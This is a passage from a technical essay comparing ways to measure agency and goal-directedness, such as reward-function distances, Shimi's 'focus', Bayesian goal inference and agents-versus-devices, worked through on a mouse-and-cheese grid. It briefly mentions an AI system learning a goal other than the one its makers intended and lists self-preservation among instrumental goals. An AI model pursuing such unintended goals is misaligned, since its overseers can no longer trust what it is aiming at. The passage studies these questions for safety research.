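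Suppose that three in four of the mice's trials reward the cheese and the fourth follows the householder's standard, which penalises it. The average return is ¾(2p − 1) + ¼(1 − 2p) = p − ½, or 0.3, 0 and −0.3 for the three mice. Each mouse would average the same in a single cage where a lottery chose the standard before every trial. If the two standards had equal weight, all three mice would average 0. So if a score from one environment measures only fit, so does an average over all environments.

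The weights are open to dispute. They depend on the programming language used to describe the environments, a choice that Alexander and colleagues regard as far from trivial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor to justify favouring simple ones. Even with better weights, Υ wouldn't measure agency, because it would still average reward.

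### Scoring reward functions instead of policies

The notes also avoid measuring performance, but they do so by scoring reward functions instead of policies. The mentor asks, for instance, whether an agent that maximised a given reward function would have to plan ahead, and how much reward it would lose by occasionally acting at random. On this approach, the reward function for cheese has some degree of agency regardless of how any mouse behaves.

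A score of this kind should not depend on arbitrary features of the reward values. If two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, they express the same preferences, and it would be odd to call one more agentic than the other. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other.

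*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If the mouse gets +10 for the cheese and −10 otherwise, instead of +1 and −1, every return is ten times as large and the returns stay in the same order.

*Potential shaping* gives each state s a numerical potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. A trainer might use it to encourage a mouse along a corridor, with a bonus for each step towards the cheese and an equal penalty for each step back. Without discounting, a mouse that paces back and forth gains nothing. Over a whole run, the additions sum to a constant that depends only on where the mouse starts. In the one-move grid, giving the centre a potential of −1 and every other square 0 adds 1 to both outcomes, so the rewards become 2 and 0. Halving them gives the rewards of 1 and 0 that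 produced returns of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 earlier.

*S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping that action's expected reward the same. Suppose the floor of the grid is icy, and half of all steps leave the mouse where it was. A step towards the cheese then earns +1 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 0. We could instead give a reward of −2 when such a step reaches the cheese and +2 when the mouse slips, which also averages 0. A step away from the cheese still earns −1. The mouse can't choose whether to slip, so on ice the two reward functions give every policy the same expected return, even though the new one seems to describe a mouse that dislikes cheese and likes slipping.

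| Floor and rewards | Return at 0.8 | Return at 0.5 | Return at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, +1 for cheese and −1 otherwise | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Dry, scaled by 10 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Dry, shaped by adding 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Icy, +1 for cheese and −1 otherwise | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Icy, redistributed | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Dry, with the redistributed rewards | −1.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |

The last row reverses the order. Scaling and shaping preserve the ranking of policies in every environment, but redistribution preserves it only in the environment it was worked out for. The mentor allows for this by asking for all three invariances only if agency is defined relative to an environment.

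The two aims in the notes conflict, because no informative score can both ignore the environment and stay the same under redistribution in every environment. Suppose a score did both. In a world where a step left always ends on dry ground, redistribution can change the reward for ending up wet to any number, because that never happens. In a world where the same step always ends in water, it can do the same to the reward for ending up dry. By making both changes for every state and action, we could turn any reward function into any other, and the score would have to be the same for all of them.

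The notes conclude that their definition passes all three tests. It passes the redistribution test, they argue, because redistribution changes rewards but not what happens in the world, and curiosity and empowerment, its main ingredients, depend only on what happens in the world. But this shows only that the definition of an ideal agent stays fixed, and the mentor was asking about the score of the reward function that had changed.

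### Distance from an ideal agent

Kapelko's measure has two parts, an ideal objective and a way of measuring how far a reward function is from it. The ideal comes from active inference, a theory on which living things act to avoid surprise. An organism can do this by improving its model of the world, which Kapelko links to curiosity, or by changing the world to match the model, which Kapelko links to empowerment. With a, b and m as weights, the ideal objective is

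A = a × curiosity + b × empowerment + m × (a term for any mesa-optimisers inside the system).

Curiosity is −Σ p(x) log q(x), where p(x) is the actual probability of an event and q(x) is the probability that the agent's model gives it. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the state that follows it. Mutual information is the uncertainty about that state minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known.

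Kapelko supports this choice by listing six instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, which are useful for almost any other goal. Curiosity, empowerment or both seem to cover each one. But an agent usually has instrumental goals because it wants something else. A system that gathered resources only to obtain more cheese would have a reward function about cheese, which might be far from A.

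Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) introduced the distance in *STARC* to compare a reward function that a program has learnt with the one its designers intended. Subtracting one function's values from the other's doesn't work, because multiplying a reward function by a hundred can change its values greatly without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward function and its negative also have nearly the same values, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

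Their method standardises both reward functions before comparing them. It starts by replacing each reward with

c(R)(s, a, s′) = the average over S′ of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′),

where S′ is a next state drawn from the environment's transition probabilities, and V(s) is the return that some fixed reference policy expects from s. This removes the effects of shaping and redistribution. Dividing by the overall size of the result removes scaling, and an ordinary distance between the two sets of numbers then gives the score. The distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way. A small distance also limits the regret, which is how much a system could lose by one standard through optimising the other.

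In this grid, the reference policy chooses between the two moves with equal probability, and we measure size by the gap between the best and worst possible returns. With rewards of +1 and −1, the reference policy's expected return is 0, so the standardised rewards are +½ for moving towards the cheese and −½ for moving away. Rewards of 1 and 0 give the same result. The householder's standard gives −½ and +½ respectively. The ideal objective ranks the moves equally, since both are equally predictable and neither leaves the mouse with more options, so its standardised rewards are both 0. Loving cheese and hating it are therefore equally far from ideal agency, which seems reasonable.

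### The measure against its own aims

The measure depends on the environment. On a dry floor the mouse's empowerment is 1 bit, because it can reliably reach either of two squares. On ice it is half a bit, because half of the mouse's steps do nothing. *Metric of agency*, another of the working notes, says that standardising the rewards "allows us to ignore the environment dynamics", but the formula averages over the environment's transition probabilities.

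Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this dependence but don't consider it a serious limitation, because one can sample from the environment or use the one in which the system will act. They also discuss distances that ignore transitions, such as the earlier EPIC, which would suit the notes' aim better. But they prove that, in any environment, EPIC can assign a distance close to 0 to two reward functions even when optimising one gives the worst possible result on the other. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions, the STARC distance using the formula above correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Even with EPIC, the score would still depend on the environment, because the ideal objective uses empowerment.

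A more basic difficulty is that the score depends on a system's goal and not on how the system pursues it. If all three mice have the reward function for cheese, they get the same score, and so would a stuffed mouse assigned that reward function. Scoring an actual system requires finding its reward function, and Kapelko's derivation does this by looking for one that makes the system's policy optimal. This brings success back into the measure by assuming that the system achieves its goal, so a mouse that always went the wrong way would be assigned the goal of avoiding cheese.

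Each of the three mice sometimes chooses each move. That policy is optimal only if both moves earn the same reward, so the measure would treat all three as indifferent to cheese. In the grid, the ideal objective also rewards both moves equally, so each mouse is at a distance of 0 and counts as a perfect agent. A single move is a harsh test for a measure concerned with exploration and control, and a larger environment could separate an indifferent mouse from a curious one. But the measure would still treat a mouse's unreliability as a fact about its preferences.

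Kapelko also infers that two reward functions are close if the same behaviour is optimal for both, which doesn't follow. Suppose that one mouse values cheese at 1, going hungry at 0 and a trap at −1, while another values cheese at 1, a trap at 0 and going hungry at −1. Both do best by getting the cheese. But if we standardise the two reward functions, the straight-line distance between them is 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. The difference only matters when a mouse can't get the cheese, and those are the cases that a measure of agency that doesn't require success most needs to handle.

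The paper's formula for curiosity also contains a mistake. It equates −Σ p(x) log q(x) with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the true probabilities. The expression is the cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of p. The two are equal only if p has zero entropy, which means one outcome is certain. Before the mouse looks, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If the mouse's model gives each side a probability of one half, the model is perfect and the KL divergence is 0, but the cross-entropy is 1 bit. The mistake makes no difference to an agent that can only improve its predictions, because the extra bit is constant. But an agent that can choose its surroundings could lower the cross-entropy by avoiding coin tosses, even when it has nothing left to learn about them.

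The signs also need attention. Kapelko describes A as a loss, which a system minimises, but an agent is supposed to maximise empowerment, so its weight would have to be negative. The paper describes curiosity both as reducing prediction error and as seeking it out. Those drives can conflict, since a mouse in an empty box has very little prediction error and very little to explore. The scale sought in the notes would also allow negative agency, for example in a system that wastes resources or plans to its own detriment, but a distance can't be negative.

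### Three agents from the notes

One example in the notes that the measure ought to handle is a bacterium that swims towards a chemical by sensing whether its concentration is rising or falling. It has no model of itself or of where its movements will take it, and it makes no plans, but the notes still count it as striving for instrumental goals. Bacteria also do well by the usual biological standard of survival or number of offspring, and Legg and Hutter remark that they might be the most intelligent life on Earth if that were the measure of success. The bacterium seems like an agent because of the way its swimming responds to the chemical, but Kapelko's distance would be the same for a bacterium with the same reward function that couldn't swim.

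Another example is an agent that values distant rewards highly but reacts only to what is in front of it. It heads straight for the nearest marker of its goal, ignores obstacles and never gets there, like a mouse pushing against a pane of glass with cheese behind it. The notes use this case against proposals that measure planning by the weight an agent gives to the future, since valuing a distant reward is different from knowing how to reach it. The same objection applies to Kapelko's measure, which would give this mouse the same score as one that wants the cheese just as much and walks around the glass. Both mice are plausibly trying to get the cheese, but an agency measure should probably reflect that one of them adapts its route to the obstacle.

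The notes also mention an agent that worries a lot but does nothing, and one that achieves its goal instantly. If agents were scored by return, the one that succeeds instantly would get the highest score, although it may have done nothing to cause its success. If they were scored by a distance between reward functions, the worrier's score would depend entirely on what it worries about. Judged by its behaviour alone, the worrier looks like a stone, so calling it an agent would require evidence that something inside it is working towards a goal.

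## Measuring how hard a system is trying

*Focus* proposes a measure based on what a system does rather than how often it achieves its goal. Shimi agrees with Dennett that a system is goal-directed if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well, but rejects the further assumption that the stance must predict success. For example, AlphaGo would consistently lose to AlphaZero, a later and stronger DeepMind program, but would still be trying to win.

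Shimi still allows that some minimum of competence may be necessary for having the goal of winning, since if someone plays badly enough, it becomes debatable whether they are trying to win at all. If a Go program spent every turn filling in its own territory, its moves would give us no reason to think it was trying to win. AlphaGo is a fairly easy case because it plays superbly and loses only when its opponent plays better. Agents that fail through their own mistakes are harder to judge.

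Shimi intends focus to measure one aspect of goal-directedness, not agency as a whole. When a commenter, Gordon Seidoh Worley, suggested that an agent must know what it is trying to do, Shimi agreed that an agent probably should, but said that a system can be directed towards a goal without this knowledge.

### How to calculate focus

The calculation has five steps.

1. Describe the goal as a set of states, G.
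2. Define a reward function that gives 1 in the states in G and 0 in all others.
3. Collect every policy that reinforcement learning on this reward function can produce, including the policies at intermediate stages of training.
4. Choose a distance between policies. If both policies always take the same action in the same state, one can count the states in which they differ, which is called the Hamming distance. If they choose actions with certain probabilities, Shimi suggests a distance based on the KL divergence.
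5. Find the distance between the system's policy and the set of trained policies. The system's focus on G is inversely proportional to this distance.

Shimi reasons that a policy produced by training on a goal by definition aims at that goal as fully as possible. The distance between a system's policy and the set of such policies then reflects how many of the system's actions fit with aiming at the goal. DeepMind trained AlphaGo to win, so its policy is in the set, and its focus on winning is at the maximum however many games it loses.

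Suppose that a mouse starts at one end of a corridor of ten squares, with cheese in a box beyond the tenth. In each square it can step forwards or backwards. A fully trained policy steps forwards in all ten. This mouse does the same, except that it always turns back in the sixth square, so it paces between the fifth and the sixth forever. Its return is 0, the same as that of a mouse that tries to step backwards in every square. But its policy matches the trained one in nine squares out of ten, or 90%, while the other mouse's policy matches in none. (Taken literally, "inversely proportional" would make the focus of a perfectly trained mouse infinite, so the percentage of matching states is easier to use.)

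Focus therefore distinguishes two mice that have the same return. However, the pacing mouse's 90% depends partly on squares it never enters. Someone who watches it from the start sees only what it does in the first six squares. In all six, its behaviour matches a policy for visiting the sixth square as often as possible, but it matches the cheese policy in only five. Over the whole corridor, its policy matches the cheese policy in 90% of squares and the other policy in 60%. The cheese is the better explanation only because this mouse would walk on towards the box if someone put it in squares seven to ten.

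In the one-move grid, focus adds less because every wrong move is also a failure. The table gives, in bits, the KL divergence from a trained policy to each mouse's policy. The last column assumes that training starts with a mouse that moves at random and gradually raises its probability of approaching the cheese to 1.

| Probability of moving towards the cheese | Distance from the fully trained policy | Distance from the nearest policy at any stage of training |
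|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.32 | 0.32 |

When the mice are compared with the fully trained policy, they rank in the same order as they do by return. If the comparison includes policies from every stage of training, the mouse at 0.5 has maximum focus on the cheese, even though it may have learnt nothing.

### How much training is enough

Shimi noticed that if training can be as short as one likes, every policy has maximum focus on every goal, because one can start with any policy and not train it at all. Shimi suggested requiring a minimum amount of training, perhaps enough to update the estimated value of every state, or of every action in every state, at least once.

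The corridor shows that this requirement can be too weak. SARSA, an algorithm Shimi mentions, can keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the last action towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the next action. Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and the mouse wanders about until it first finds the cheese. By then the algorithm has made an update for every square, but every update except the last replaced a 0 with another 0, so only the estimate for stepping forwards from the tenth square has risen. In the other nine squares, the mouse's policy depends on how the program breaks ties. A mouse that stepped backwards in all nine would still meet the requirement and have maximum focus on the cheese.

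The requirement can also be too strong. Joe Collman, another commenter, pointed out that a program which had visited every state in Go would already be an extremely capable player, so the set would leave out the weak players that focus is supposed to include. Shimi replied that the condition no longer seemed convincing but that there was no decent alternative yet.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this kind of training also leaves out generalisation, which Shah considers a key feature of goal-directedness. When SARSA uses a table, an update to one state doesn't affect any other state. Someone who likes sweet things might try an unfamiliar fruit and find it bitter. A policy trained on every state would already have learnt to avoid that fruit, so trying it would count against the person's focus on sweet things, even though it was reasonable. Shimi called the example "spot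 on", but replied that the person's focus could still be very good if such mistakes were rare.

Shimi had hoped to get some generalisation by including all reinforcement learning methods, especially those that learn a model of the environment. Shah replied that "all methods" would include absurd ones, such as an algorithm that outputs one fixed policy whenever its goal is G. With enough such algorithms, any policy would qualify for any goal. Shimi accepted that excluding absurd methods was the main difficulty and that reinforcement learning might be the wrong basis for the measure, but still thought there must be some way to calculate focus instead of competence.

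Also, training on a goal probably doesn't always produce a policy that aims at it. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) discuss the risk that an AI system learns a different goal from the one its makers intended. Such a system could have maximum focus on a goal it isn't pursuing.

Xu and Rivera's measure doesn't require anyone to name the goal. In one version, it compares two ways of generating policies: picking a policy at random, or picking a reward function at random and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's score is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. In small simulated worlds with ten states and four actions, they trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as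 more goal-directed tended to stay put less and to keep more states within reach. Because the second method picks nearly optimal policies, a system that pursues its goal badly gets little credit for pursuing it.

### Neighbouring goals and goals that are too easy

Michele Campolo raised a different problem, using a row of N states. In each state the agent can go on to the next one or return to the first. If training rewards one agent for reaching state k and another for reaching state k + 1, their policies differ mainly in state k, where the first turns back and the second goes on. The policies agree in about 90% of the states when there are ten, and in about 99.9% when there are a thousand. Each agent therefore has almost maximum focus on the other's goal.

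Shimi suggested that we may be unable to distinguish the two goals by behaviour. That seems too pessimistic, since anyone who watched the first agent for one trip would see it turn back just before the other's goal. The Hamming distance is a poor measure here because it counts every state equally, even though one action can decide where the trip ends. Flint similarly worried that changing a single crucial parameter in a neural network could make highly goal-directed behaviour chaotic. Shimi answered that focus compares what policies do, not the code or networks that produce them. This answers Flint's worry, but in the corridor a tiny difference in behaviour is still enough to make the mouse miss the cheese forever.

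A goal can also be too easy. If G contains every state, all policies are optimal and everything has maximum focus on it, including the pacing mouse and a stone. Shimi would correct for this by giving a goal less weight the more states it contains. The corridor has eleven states, counting the box. If we divide focus by the size of the goal, the pacing mouse scores 0.9 for the cheese and 1/11, or about 0.09, for being anywhere. The correction works here, but size is a poor guide to how trivial a goal is. Winning at Go is not a more trivial goal than ending the game in one particular position, even though it covers an enormous number of final positions.

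Collman didn't want a system that fetches bananas to count as fully focused on "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". Collman proposed defining a goal across many environments and basing a system's focus on the environment in which it is furthest from a trained policy. These environments should include one that has no bananas but has a chessboard on which the system could win in one move. A system trained on the combined goal would make the move, but one that only fetches bananas would ignore it. Shimi liked the idea but doubted that it would help, arguing that a system's focus on a larger goal is always at least as high as its focus on a smaller goal within it. This isn't true in the environment without bananas. Training on bananas alone never produces a reward there, so the banana-fetcher's policy is as good as any other for that goal, but it is clearly wrong for the combined one.

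Using many environments also helps when the goal is absent, as with the cat at the empty mousehole. No policy earns reward in an environment without a mouse, so the cat's focus on catching mice would depend mostly on its policy for environments that have one.

### Inferring goals from failed plans

Another approach is to ask what kind of planning would lead to an agent's mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent that searches through possible future situations for a route to its goal, with a randomly chosen limit on how many it examines. The limit averaged 38 in their main tests of accuracy. If the agent reaches the limit before finding a complete route, it follows a partial plan to the last situation it examined and plans again from there.

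The search favours situations with a low estimated total cost,

f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g),

where c(s) is the cost of reaching situation s and h(s, g) is a heuristic, a rough estimate of how far s is from the goal g. The agent examines s with a probability proportional to exp(−f(s, g)/γ), so a higher γ makes the search more random.

An observer infers a goal by running this model in reverse. A program starts with a list of possible goals and simulates many agents with different goals and partial plans. As the real agent moves, the program gives more weight to the simulated agents whose moves match. The weights approximate the probability of each goal given the behaviour so far.

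Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this in a game called Doors, Keys & Gems, in which an agent in a maze wants one of three coloured gems. Each key opens one door and can't be used again. In one run, the agent wants the blue gem but uses its only key on the first door in the way, without first collecting two other keys it needs, so it can never reach the gem. The program identifies the blue gem as the most likely goal when the agent turns towards the door, and its answer stays the same after the key is gone.

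Two older methods get this run wrong. One, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the agent knows the value of every action but sometimes chooses a worse one by chance. It gives the red gem the highest probability, and its estimates stop changing once the agent has no route to any gem. The other assumes that an agent can always still reach its goal, so after the failure it returns to equal probabilities for all three gems. This discards good evidence about what the agent was doing, since the method had already ruled out the red gem.

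The new program's judgements also resembled people's. In a pilot study with at most eight participants, people watched ten runs, six of which involved detours or failures, and rated how likely each goal was. Their average ratings correlated at 0.89 with the program's, compared with 0.51 for inverse reinforcement learning, even though that method had advance access to the agents' routes.

The next table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when a run was three-quarters complete.

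| Task | Possible goals | Limited planning | Inverse reinforcement learning | The same, with routes known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger to a destination | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

These figures are weaker evidence about failure than the single run with the blue gem, because most of the tasks don't allow irreversible failure. The table mainly shows whether a method can cope with detours. Inverse reinforcement learning did no better than chance on two tasks because its calculations were too large to finish properly, not because of how it treats mistakes. The new program did fairly well on plans made by five people, identifying the goal 79% of the time with gems and 73% with blocks.

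### Effort and competence

Commenting on *Focus*, Zhi-Xuan pointed out that the model separates limits on an agent's competence from limits on its effort. The heuristic roughly corresponds to competence, and the search budget to effort. The grandmaster who glances at the board between telephone calls has an excellent heuristic and a small budget, while the beginner who thinks for an hour has a poor heuristic and a large budget. Separating the two comes closer than focus to measuring how hard a system is trying, because focus counts a mistake the same way whether it comes from laziness or ignorance. But the tests measured only how well the program inferred goals, not how well it inferred budgets.

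The program also assumes that the agent has one of the goals on its list. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the program would assign a goal even to a stone lying in the maze. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name the short, fixed list as a limitation. A later system, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), addresses this by describing goals as short computer programs, which can include subgoals and rules about their order.

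In the one-move grid, a planner of this kind that wants the cheese moves towards it at least half the time, however random its search. It could easily behave like the mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, but not, in the long run, like the mouse that does so with probability 0.2. To explain the second mouse as a failed cheese-seeker, we would have to give it a reversed heuristic that rates the empty side as closer to the cheese. But if we can choose the heuristic freely, we can explain almost any behaviour as a failed attempt at almost any goal. This is a general problem in separating goals from irrationality.

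Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended the model to cover slips, such as dropping a block by accident, and temporary confusion about the goal itself. They also compared it with larger groups of people. In one of their Doors, Keys & Gems runs, the agent wastes a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem. As soon as the agent opened that door, the 18 people in the analysis recognised the red gem as its goal, although they knew the agent could no longer reach it. A model that allowed only for random errors in action shifted its estimate of the goal towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach.

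In another run, an agent trying to spell "pear" stacks its blocks as "paer". People identified the intended word before the agent corrected itself, while the simpler model rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Across all the runs, the correlation between the full model and people's judgements was 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the words. When the only mistakes were slips, simpler models did slightly better.

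Alanqary and colleagues mainly explain how people attribute goals. Their participants were often right, but the researchers had chosen each simulated agent's goal from a list that the participants could see. People watching a real animal or an unfamiliar program have no such list.

### Failed attempts and young children

From an early age, people can recognize what someone is trying to do even when the attempt fails. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds, in four groups of ten, with five unfamiliar objects, including a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard and a box with a button to press with a stick. The first group watched an adult complete each action three times. The second group watched him try and fail three times, without showing in his words or face that he had failed. His hand slipped off the dumbbell, for example, or the stick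 missed the button to the left, then to the right, then too high. The third group watched him handle the objects without attempting the actions, and the fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

The children who had seen only failures performed an average of 4.0 of the five intended actions, compared with 3.8 for those who had seen successes, which was not a significant difference. The averages were 1.0 for the children who had watched the adult handle the objects and 1.2 for those who had seen no demonstration. The children who had seen failures did not find the actions by trial and error, since they took about five seconds on average, compared with about four for those who had seen successes. They could have copied the adult's misses instead, because nine of the ten children who had watched him handle the objects copied at least one of his arbitrary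 movements.

In a second experiment, sixty other children saw either a person's hands or a pair of mechanical pincers slip off the dumbbell. The movements were nearly the same, but 60% of the children who had watched the person then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the pincers. The children evidently relied on more than the movements. A measure based only on movements, such as focus, could not distinguish the hands from the pincers.

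Meltzoff leaves open whether the children attributed an intention to the adult, as a state of mind, or only saw his action as having a goal. Either way, they were mistaken about him. Meltzoff explains in a footnote that the adult was only trying to give the impression that he was trying to pull the dumbbell apart.

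## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

A program that has to choose from a list of goals will assign a goal even to a stone. One way to avoid this is to add a rival explanation that doesn't mention goals and see which explanation predicts the behaviour better. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as a device, which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, with describing it as an agent, which optimises some function, apart from occasional mistakes.

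Three of Dennett's examples show how the comparison is meant to work. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground, which wouldn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe as following a rule ("if it is too cold, start heating") or as wanting the room to be warm. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is much shorter. That short description would be just as useful if the network lost a hundred games, because it predicts the network's moves and not its results.

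### Agents and devices

The method starts by giving the two explanations equal probability. After watching the system, an observer calculates

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, and D is its probability if the system is a device.

The agent has an error rate, ε. It takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise chooses evenly among the rest. The observer doesn't know ε, so the method averages over every value from 0 to 1. Suppose that each of T steps offers one best action and one other, and that the system takes the best action k times. The average then works out as

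A = 1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k)),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. If there are several possible goals, the method averages over those too.

Orseau and colleagues tested this in a small simulated maze where the possible goals were four coloured balloons. The system was a triangle that could move up, down, left or right. The device explanation assumed that the triangle could respond only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it. The table gives the negative log likelihood of each route under the two explanations. A lower number means the explanation predicted the route better, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

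| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Changed goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The 66-step route is the most relevant to failure. It has 30 unnecessary steps, so it must contain at least 15 wrong moves, yet the odds are still nearly 100,000 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so most directions at most points would have been wrong, and even a system that often made wrong moves had to choose well much of the time to get there. If the triangle chose each direction with equal probability, the score for this route would be 91.5, so the agent explanation is also much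 better than chance.

For the triangle that actually moved at random, that assumption gives 138.6, which is better than the result from either explanation. The method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but this only compares the two explanations with each other, and both are poor.

On one route, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns towards another before reaching it. An agent with a single fixed goal is a poor explanation of this route, with a score of 92.14, and the device explanation scores better. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agent change its goal, with a probability that falls as the route gets longer, and its score improves to 30.30. The abandoned goal can then still explain the first part of the route.

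### The mouse as an agent or a device

To apply the same method to the mouse, suppose that the cheese is on the left in five of ten trials and on the right in the other five. The agent explanation has one unknown, the error rate. The device explanation has two, because the mouse could respond differently to cheese on each side.

| Behaviour in ten trials | Probability if an agent seeking cheese | Probability if a device | Resulting probability of an agent |
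|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the cheese ten times | 1/11 | 1/36 | 77% |
| Towards it eight times, four on each side | 1/495 | 1/900 | 65% |
| Towards it five times, three on one side and two on the other | 1/2,772 | 1/3,600 | 56% |
| Towards it twice, once on each side | 1/495 | 1/900 | 65% |
| Left every time | 1/2,772 | 1/36 | 1% |

The method gives even a mouse that never misses the cheese only a 77% probability of being an agent, because in a world with one move, as with the thermostat, a goal and a simple rule are almost the same description. It does better with the mouse that always goes left, which it classifies as almost certainly a device, although that mouse gets five cheeses, as many as the mouse at 0.5.

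The mouse at 0.2 scores as well as the mouse at 0.8. Since the error rate can take any value up to 1, the method can treat the mouse at 0.2 as a cheese-seeker that makes a mistake about 80% of the time. This is a very generous allowance for failure, and the method would make the same allowance for a mouse that was avoiding the cheese. A coin toss would produce any particular sequence with probability 1/1,024, which is higher than either explanation gives for the mouse at 0.5. The 56% is therefore no evidence that this mouse is an agent.

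The method gives much less credit for agency when failure is systematic. The mouse described earlier paces forever between the fifth and sixth squares of a corridor with cheese at the end. In 100 steps it moves towards the cheese 52 times and away from it 48 times. The hypothesis that the mouse is an agent seeking the cheese with random errors scores 71.3, slightly worse than the 69.3 for tossing a coin, since lower scores are better. The hypothesis that it is a device responding only to its last step scores about 21. The method would therefore assign almost all the probability to the mouse being a device, although Shimi's measure gave a 90% match with a policy for reaching the cheese.

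Real mistakes are often systematic. An average chess player who faces a grandmaster overlooks the same kinds of threat again and again, rather than playing good moves with occasional random ones. Language models can also make patterned mistakes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model navigate a grid with a useless key in it. The model still reached its goal in 98.9% of runs, but 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

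The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. Ideally, the observer would include every program that a computer could run and give shorter programs more weight. But one such program is an interpreter, which takes a goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. Describing an agent as a device would then lengthen the description by at most the length of the interpreter, so the agent explanation could never score better by more than a fixed margin, however much behaviour was observed. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. This creates the opposite risk, that everything will look like an agent, because the agent explanation is not penalised for the time its planning takes. To compensate, they would penalise complicated goals more heavily. They accept that the answer depends on the observer's background knowledge and limits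 on computation.

### Every level of competence

MacDermott and colleagues also measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, but they compare it with chance instead of with a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses a different model of imperfect agents. MEG has four steps.

1. Choose a reward function that represents the possible goal.
2. For every expected return that some policy could achieve, from the worst to the best, find the most random policy that achieves it.
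3. Find which of these policies best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that gives every action the same probability.

The second step allows for failure because it produces a prediction for an agent with this goal at every level of performance, from poor to brilliant. Choosing the most random policy at each level avoids assuming anything about the agent except its goal and how well it achieves it.

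The formula is

MEG(π) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | o) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the system's policy, and m is one of the policies from the second step. The sum covers all the system's decisions. At each one, o is what the system observes, d is the action it takes and n is the number of actions available. E is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

In many standard problems, including the mouse's, the policies from the second step are "soft-optimal". They have the form

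m(d | o) = exp(β × Q(o, d)) / Σ exp(β × Q(o, d′)),

where the sum covers every available action d′. In a one-move problem, Q(o, d) is simply the expected reward for taking action d after observing o. In a longer problem, it also reflects what an equally imperfect agent could go on to earn, with an allowance for the randomness of its later choices.

The rationality parameter, β, sets the level of competence. At 0, the policy is completely random. As β rises, better actions become more likely, and an infinite β means always taking a best action. A negative β favours worse actions. When β is positive, a soft-optimal agent therefore makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, unlike the agent in Orseau and colleagues' method, which is equally likely to make any mistake.

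With rewards of +1 for the cheese and −1 otherwise, a soft-optimal mouse moves towards the cheese with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)). This equals 0.8 when β is log 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability that this policy gives to the actual mouse's moves is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

A coin toss would give log ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the MEG of the mouse at 0.8. These are natural logarithms, so 0.69 equals one bit.

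| Probability of moving towards the cheese | Best β | MEG, cheese rewarded | MEG, cheese penalised | Signed MEG, cheese rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.19 |

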